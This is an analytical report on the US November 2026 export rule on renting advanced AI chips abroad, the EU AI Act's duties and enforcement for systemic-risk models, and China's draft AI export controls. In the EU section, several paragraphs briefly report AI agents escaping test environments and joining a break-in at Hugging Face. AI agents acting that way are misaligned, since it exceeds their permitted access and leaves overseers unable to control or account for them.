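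BIS's support for the bill does not prove that the rule is unlawful, because an agency can ask for clearer powers while believing it already has some. BIS's position is strongest for new exports, since even under the 2009 letter, conditions on hardware can restrict remote users. It is weaker for chips that left the United States without such conditions, and weakest for past rentals, because BIS had given companies little reason to think they needed a licence.

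Some companies are already preparing for stricter enforcement. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that NVIDIA has warned customers about the bill and indicated that it will not sell to any that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same threshold in its reading of the 2023 rule.

The bill would still matter if courts upheld everything BIS has done, because the November rule applies to data centers abroad, while either version of the bill would also let BIS control a Chinese company in Shanghai using chips in Virginia. As of mid-November 2026, the Senate had not passed the bill. Unless both chambers agree on the same text before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it for a third time.

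## The November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips

BIS published its rule on remote access on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS takes public comments afterwards. The licence requirement applies if a supplier of advanced chips knows that a data center outside the United States provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

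In an article for National Law Review (2026), the law firm Sheppard lists three ways a Chinese company could get the computing power of chips it was not allowed to buy. It could rent chips in a foreign data center, have them diverted through a third country, or design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule has measures against all three, but those on renting are the main new part.

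BIS justifies these measures by what the computing power might produce, such as models that help to develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. Following an executive order, it writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout. But whether a company needs a licence depends on how many chips its customer can use. The company does not have to test a model or count training operations, and BIS can act before a model exists.

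### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Counting in 16-bit numbers gives almost the same result, because the chip is half as fast and the numbers are twice as long. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses the threshold. Sheppard worked out the equivalent for other hardware:

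| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second on each chip, 758 H100s perform

758 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24

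operations in a year, or roughly 10^25. That is a tenth of the 10^26 in the September 2024 proposal. The same chips would need about four years to repeat the training of the largest Llama 3 model, and more than ten to reach 10^26. Renting them would cost about $12 million a year at $1.80 per chip-hour.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let many customers receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. A low threshold makes some sense if BIS is worried about both training and running models, as its mention of both suggests. With 758 H100s, a company can adapt an existing model or serve one to many users. But 800 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model, so BIS may have to review many customers of no military interest.

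Because TPP measures speed, the length of a rental does not affect whether it crosses the threshold. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week crosses it, but can perform only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that time. If the company instead rents 700 for two years, it stays below the threshold and can perform more than seventy times as many operations.

The best-known Chinese rentals are far above the limit. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit if they are B200s. Data centers with contracts of this size now need a licence even in Japan, which was on the AI Diffusion Rule's list of partners.

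The threshold also applies to "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work between them, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. The links can be physical or digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule does not clearly resolve whether a data center must add together the computing power it rents to unrelated customers at one site. For example, if a data center in Norway rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither company crosses the threshold, but together they have access to 12.7 million TPP.

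A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but well enough for running many copies of a finished model.

### Who counts as a restricted customer

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the same test BIS used in its October 2023 chip controls. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the parent-company provision was meant to prevent firms from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries. The nationality of a customer's employees does not matter, so a provider can mostly avoid the questions that made the June order against Anthropic hard to follow.

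China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Lebanon, Venezuela and Zimbabwe as D:5 countries. A Cambodian bank would face the same limit as a Chinese AI laboratory, though it is unlikely to want as many as 758 H100s.

BIS also wanted to cover middlemen. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule applies when a data center rents chips to a company from an unrestricted country that then does one of three things:

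- trains a model for a restricted company
- takes part in training one
- provides models to a restricted company

Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for an insurer in Beijing. The contract with the data center names only the start-up, but the data center's supplier may need a licence if it knows the computing power is for the insurer. This is a sensible precaution, since a Chinese developer could otherwise pay a foreign company to do its training.

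The rule is much harder to apply to providing models. If the start-up serves a finished chatbot to 5,000 companies, 50 of them Chinese, the same chips serve all of them, so it is hard to say how much of the chips' TPP the start-up is providing "for" the Chinese companies. The share would probably be below the threshold for most ordinary services, but a large model provider with many Chinese customers could exceed it. The rule could then affect who uses a finished model, as the June order did, but by restricting the supply of chips to the data center that runs it.

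### Checking the customer's customers

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", so a supplier might try to avoid it by not asking who its customers are. BIS addresses this in a note to the new rule by requiring two layers of checks.

A company selling chips or servers to a foreign data center must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. The screening must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before shipping.

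In May 2025, BIS treated a cloud provider's inability to confirm where its customers were based as a warning sign. The new rule turns that warning sign into a presumption, so BIS no longer has to prove what chip sellers actually knew. This gives sellers a strong reason to press data centers for answers, and a data center that keeps its customer list private may now find that nobody will sell it chips.

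The questions about ownership and control go further than the headquarters test. BIS, as quoted by Sheppard, wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a start-up might move its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore while its Chinese investors keep control, and under a headquarters test alone it would no longer count as a Chinese company.

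Lawyers disagree about what happens then. Holland & Knight thinks BIS appears to include control in its idea of an "ultimate parent". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the restricted group includes companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in D:5 countries. Katten describes the licence test in terms of headquarters and treats ownership as part of the checks. A cautious data center operator will probably refuse the start-up, or apply for a licence it may not need.

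The duties continue after the sale. A company that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that switching them to a restricted use later requires permission from BIS. Whoever has the chips at the time must get that permission, even if they bought them second-hand. American-run data centers abroad have the same duty.

A data center also cannot avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers. Export law normally exempts many foreign products if American parts make up only a small share of their value. The new rule removes that exemption for a server containing covered American chips if the company moving or supplying it knows of a prohibited use.

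These checks resemble the ones Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 for customers from any country, but their purpose is narrower. Under the November rule, a British developer with 50,000 H100s and an unidentified investor needs no licence unless the investigation finds a link to Macau or a D:5 country.

### The exception for recommender systems

Only one exception depends on the kind of AI system the customer runs. No licence is needed if the customer uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses products to display on a shopping site or videos to show in a social media feed. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security as advanced general models.

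The exception covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. These systems may use a person's past behaviour, earlier transactions or the features of the items. A system that generates text, images, video, software or other new content does not qualify. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. A Chinese shopping site could therefore use the exception for software that ranks shoes, but probably not if a language model also writes a personal sales pitch for each pair.

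The exception requires a report to BIS. Katten says the report must include the customer's identity, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. BIS will therefore have a record of some very large Chinese rentals even though they do not need its approval.

It is reasonable to exempt a harmless use like recommender systems, and the exception probably spares some of the largest retailers and social media companies a lot of trouble. But a chip that ranks videos can be used to train a language model later the same day. Monitoring its power use might reveal that the customer was training something, but companies have to train recommender systems too. The provider would need to tell what kind of model it was, which is harder.

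Katten also found a conflict in the document. The regulation exempts qualifying recommender systems, but a passage in BIS's introduction suggests that data centers already serving them may continue for only 90 days without a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Licences, and the deadline in February

Under the new requirement, BIS can approve rentals and will review each application individually, whereas it still presumes that it will refuse most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a powerful chip in Malaysia than of buying one. This fits Heim and Egan's argument that a government can be more flexible about rentals because it can end them. It also partly answers CSET's worry about losing information, since BIS will learn from the applications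 who wants computing power and how much.

The United States already had a more lenient policy on exporting lower-performance chips to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with individual review for NVIDIA's H200 and equivalent or less advanced chips. To qualify, the exporter must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, that production for China will not take factory capacity from those customers, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips.

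According to the law firm Pillsbury, the application has to cover how the recipient checks its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. Without these checks, a buyer approved for its own commercial work could rent the chips to a military laboratory. The January rule also caps shipments of each product, such as NVIDIA's H200, to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States.

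Under the January rule, a Chinese company can apply to buy 1,000 H200s for a data center in Shanghai, where American officials have very little control over them. If it wants to rent the same chips in Norway, where they would be much easier to cut off, the data center's supplier also needs a licence under the November rule. BIS may treat the two applications differently, but the rules do not consistently favour the arrangement that leaves the United States more control.

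Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and stresses that a data center must have the licence by then, not just have applied for one. If BIS is slow, a data center that applies promptly could still have to cut off its customer or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" in this passage, but WilmerHale assumes it means the same 12 million TPP.

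A customer that was already renting 32,000 H100s on November 19 could finish a training run of 10^26 operations just before the ninety-day deadline and take the weights away. No Chinese company is known to have rented that many chips in one place.

### Five countries and pressure on their governments

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high there. Sheppard notes that the four Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, partly because data centers there were serving Chinese customers.

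A Malaysian hospital group that wants a few dozen H100s for medical research therefore needs its supplier to get a licence, even though its order is a small fraction of 12 million TPP. BIS will decide such applications individually. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, both of which an honest buyer can do little to change.

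Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The exemption does not cover the rule on remote access, so an American cloud company can import chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a licence but needs one if it plans to rent 758 H100s there to a Chinese customer.

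This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which have to wait for permission to buy any covered chips. It may suit BIS to have more of the region's computing power run by companies it can easily regulate, but a Malaysian provider is likely to see this as protectionism.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved organisations. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip controls or a lower status in the American export system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

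The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, the week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures could help Malaysian officials find a large cluster, but they would not by themselves show who was renting it.

### Chips that stay in the United States

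The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. Sheppard explains that the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The note on customer checks also refers to a "foreign data center", and BIS's introduction describes data centers outside the United States.

A Shanghai company could therefore rent 30,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the November rule, while a Norwegian data center would need a licence to rent the same company 758. The controls on training models for military intelligence could still apply to the Virginia rental.

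If the rule leads some Chinese customers to rent chips in Virginia instead of Southeast Asia, American officials may learn more about them. But the rule's wording probably has more to do with the limits of export law than with a plan to bring this about.

### The 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the older control on chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS now reads that control as covering data centers where one such company uses more than half of the computing power. It says the control always had this meaning, and that it also covers chips such a company buys through somebody else.

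The two controls work differently, because one depends on the amount of computing power and the other on the customer's share:

| Data center | Chips rented to one Chinese company | Covered by the 12 million TPP limit? | Covered by the 2023 rule as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | No, 9.5 million TPP | Yes, 60% |
| 20,000 H100s | 1,000 | Yes, 15.8 million TPP | No, 5% |
| 20,000 H100s | 15,000 | Yes, 237 million TPP | Yes, 75% |

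BIS's reading is plausible in some cases. If a middleman fills a warehouse in Johor with chips that a single Chinese company will use, it is natural to say that the chips are "for" that company. It is less natural to say so when a general cloud provider buys chips for many customers and one of them, a Chinese company, grows until it uses 51% of the chips.

In the same 2023 document, BIS was still asking the public what to do about remote use, which is also awkward for the agency. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both describe such rentals as open to Chinese companies before November 2026.

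BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves voluntarily. Under BIS's interpretation, a data center operator that rented most of its chips to Tencent or a similar customer in 2024 now has to choose between reporting something it thought was legal and hoping that BIS does not investigate. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before doing either. A court might eventually reject the interpretation, but few companies that depend on American chips will want to test it.

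### The first reactions

Law firms that advise chip companies and data centers published much of the early criticism, and their complaints are mostly practical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give a data center the right to ask who its customers' customers are, and that companies will have to find a way to measure TPP reliably across their whole customer base. This is difficult because cloud software moves jobs between machines and customers can add chips for a few hours. Katten advises data centers to prohibit restricted use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit or suspend customers. It gives similar warnings to banks, because a data center that loses its largest tenant may not be able to repay its loans.

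These burdens are real, but the largest rentals are the easiest to identify. A data center operator that leases 15,000 chips to Tencent knows who its customer is. Most of the difficulty is near the threshold, or with customers whose own clients are hard to trace, so a higher threshold would remove much of the burden while still covering the deals that worry BIS most. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

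The measures on foreign chip factories also affect countries that are not involved in renting chips. Holland & Knight says some Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption, because companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" designers and need a separate approval from BIS. Without that approval, a factory needs a licence to supply them with certain advanced chips they designed.

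Much of the pressure in Washington was for stricter controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes criticism from both parties of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. Some of the criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major NVIDIA customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress were seeking investigations and tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. President Trump had also talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it was unclear what he meant to do.

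China has reason to object because the rule treats its companies' foreign subsidiaries as Chinese wherever they are. China could respond with limits on rare earths, as it did in 2025. Chinese customers can also rent in Virginia, keep each rental below the threshold, or move to data centers with Chinese chips. CSET predicted in 2024 that restrictions would drive customers away. Contracts that come up for licensing by February should provide some of the first direct evidence of whether that prediction was right.

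## The European Union and China

In the European Union, the rules for a powerful AI model are almost the same wherever its developer is based. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). China's draft export rules of October 2026 are also based on a model's features, but they control what leaves the country.

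The Act uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model, not a cloud provider. Its rules on general-purpose models give no role to a company that only rents out chips. They cover a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented machines in Virginia and sells it in France, but apparently not one that trains the same model in Frankfurt and sells it only in Brazil.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

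*Article 51* of the EU AI Act puts a model in the Act's strictest class, models with "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities" (abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models) or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass that threshold in less than ten days. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure.

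The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model during training. If the two weeks began only when the run passed 10^25 operations, many runs would end before the notice was due.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company that used a lot of computing power to train a mediocre model might succeed. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission is not persuaded.

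The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of weights, the training data, the training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. The law presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, whoever they are. A developer can ask the Commission to review a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

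### The duties, and what changes them

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's list of dangers includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

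A voluntary code of practice offers one way to show compliance. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

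A French and a Chinese developer of the same model owe the same tests and reports. The Chinese one must also appoint a representative in the EU, so that the Commission has someone to contact. Other circumstances change the duties more:

- **Open release.** A developer that publishes its model under a free licence escapes much of the ordinary documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk.
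- **Modification by another company.** Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the line is at 2 × 10^25, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it.
- **Age.** Developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models already on the market before August 2, 2025, into line, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

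The modification rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt existing models. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without legally becoming its developer. The Commission could still act against the original developer, but if the weights were public, that developer could do little about the altered copy.

### From a question to a recall

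The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Its powers run from mild to severe:

1. It can request documents and other information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, if the information is not enough or it suspects a systemic risk.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

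The European Commission's *Article 93*, which contains the last two powers, requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission does not have to try a milder measure before a recall. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the case.

A recall would work well against a model that people use over the internet, because the developer can switch it off for European customers. It would work badly against open weights, because the developer could take down its own download page but could not delete the copies on other people's machines.

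The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, as well as for a dangerous model.

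The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect a few days before that date, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those built into regulated products. It did not change how general-purpose models are classified, what their developers must do or what powers the Commission has over them.

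### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on August 24. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions were about copyright and training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about safety.

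Much of the urgency came from the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and in Anthropic's three cases a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoting the news agency AFP).

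On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

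The answers arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest, requesting information, and had fined no one under these rules.

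### Does the Act cover an accident in the laboratory?

The planned proceedings would face a legal problem because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's accidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these accidents, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt.

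The Commission's best argument is that developers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial with real users better than an agent that escapes from a simulation, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on it alone.

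The companies' position is strongest for a model they had not yet released anywhere and weaker for one Europeans were already using, because the developer then had continuing duties to manage its risks. Regnier replied in September that the Act is "fully enforced", which is true of the Commission's powers but does not settle how far they extend.

### Self-reporting, staff and the American objection

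In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society, two other civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others object that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. This is a good criticism, especially since a commissioner has admitted learning about incidents from newspapers. A cloud provider's bills could help to check a developer's claim about compute, but the Act does not require cloud providers to report them.

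The Commission can now demand access to a model. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. But before enforcement began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people could examine a few leading models in some depth, but not check every claim made by 30 companies.

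Others thought the Commission was too timid. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had met the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted the Commission to use its powers early and concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, because the first months would influence enforcement for years. A Commission official replied that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The requests in August suggest that the office did more than talk, though asking questions is a much weaker step than ordering a company to change a model.

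President Trump makes the opposite complaint, that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. The text of the Act does not support this, and neither do the first requests, which also went to companies in Europe and Asia. But American companies build many of the most capable models, so a neutral rule will often affect them most. If the first two formal cases are against OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission will have to show that it would treat a European laboratory the same way after a similar accident.

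### China's draft of October 16

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

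For other large models, an exporter would need a licence to send abroad the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, unpublished design details or methods for efficient training. ChinaTalk describes three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the global top ten

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models had passed the second threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

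The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. In the formula C = 6 × N × D, N is then roughly the number of weights in use at one time. Suppose a model has 2 × 10^12 weights, uses 10^11 of them at once and trains on 3 × 10^13 pieces of data. Its training takes

6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

If every weight were in use all the time, the figure would be twenty times higher, or 3.6 × 10^26 operations. China's developers are short of chips and often use designs that activate only some of the weights at a time, so counting weights catches models that counting operations would miss. But a threshold based on weights is easy to evade, because a developer can stop at 1.9 trillion weights.

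The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model could qualify through its overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, as measured by "mainstream" testing organisations and platforms that the draft does not name. Rankings often differ, and a cheap, popular model could make the list on usage alone. A model might also become a controlled export after its developer had signed a contract, because a competitor's drop to eleventh place moved it into the top ten.

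The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data". Chinese regulators define this broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. ChinaTalk treats each threshold as sufficient. If the condition applies, the control could be much narrower.

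### Weights abroad, users online

Putting a restricted model's weights on computers outside China would count as an export. Letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, although the United States had treated such use as an export in June. A company in Shanghai could therefore serve customers in Jakarta from its data center in China without a licence.

A Chinese developer might want to run its model on machines in Indonesia to provide faster service there. The Straits Times reports that a developer might get an automatic licence to run its model on foreign infrastructure that it owns. Developers have no such assurance for rented machines, which matters to companies like Z.ai, a Chinese developer that offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Beijing has some reason to treat rented machines differently, since a foreign cloud company controls the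 hardware that stores the weights. But the distinction favours large companies that can afford their own data centres abroad.

Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. The controls are meant to keep technology in China, but ChinaTalk points out that these provisions give developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

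The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. The exemptions fit this aim poorly, because published weights would help an attacker more than a secret training method would. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, which explains the draft better. A trade secret is no longer worth protecting once its owner publishes it, and customers who use a model through a website learn few of its secrets.

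### Registration before the final list

The ministry took comments until November 15 and apparently had not published a final list by early December. But since October 16, exporters have had to register exports of all 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list with an interim requirement like this, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

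A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreigner or lets a foreign entity take control of it. The company must list the recipient, the end user and the intended use on the form, so officials will know who is getting the technology even though the thresholds describe only the model. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for developers who publish their weights.

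The rule on changes of control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, they could apply export law to a similar purchase even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer in Shenzhen quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), advises companies to check acquisitions and licensing deals as well as ordinary technology sales.

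Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says in the same article that an export control is usually not a ban, and the ministry says most of the technology will remain freely exportable. Wendy Cutler, a trade expert, sees the controls as a tool that lets Beijing control how much goes abroad and where. Both could be right, because a licensing office can approve nearly everything for years and then refuse exports to one country.

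### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model with 2.2 trillion weights, using 2 × 10^25 operations. It passes China's threshold for size and the EU's threshold for compute. If China adopted the draft unchanged, the rules would apply roughly as follows:

| What the company does | China's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serves customers in Paris from computers in Shanghai | No licence | Full duties for systemic risk |
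| Serves them from rented computers in Frankfurt | Licence needed | The same duties |
| Publishes the weights for anyone, including Europeans | Probably an automatic licence, then no control | The same duties |
| Sells the weights to a Singaporean company that uses them only in Asia | Licence needed | None |

The EU's rules apply to a model when the public in the EU uses it, wherever the computers running it are located. Whether a chatbot offered to users in Paris needs a licence under China's rules depends on whether the technology crosses China's border.

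European and Chinese rules could also conflict. If the Commission evaluated the model, it could ask for access through a programming interface, which China's draft would allow. But it could also ask for source code, and handing over unpublished code might be a controlled export. The company could then face a European fine for refusing or a Chinese penalty for complying without a licence.
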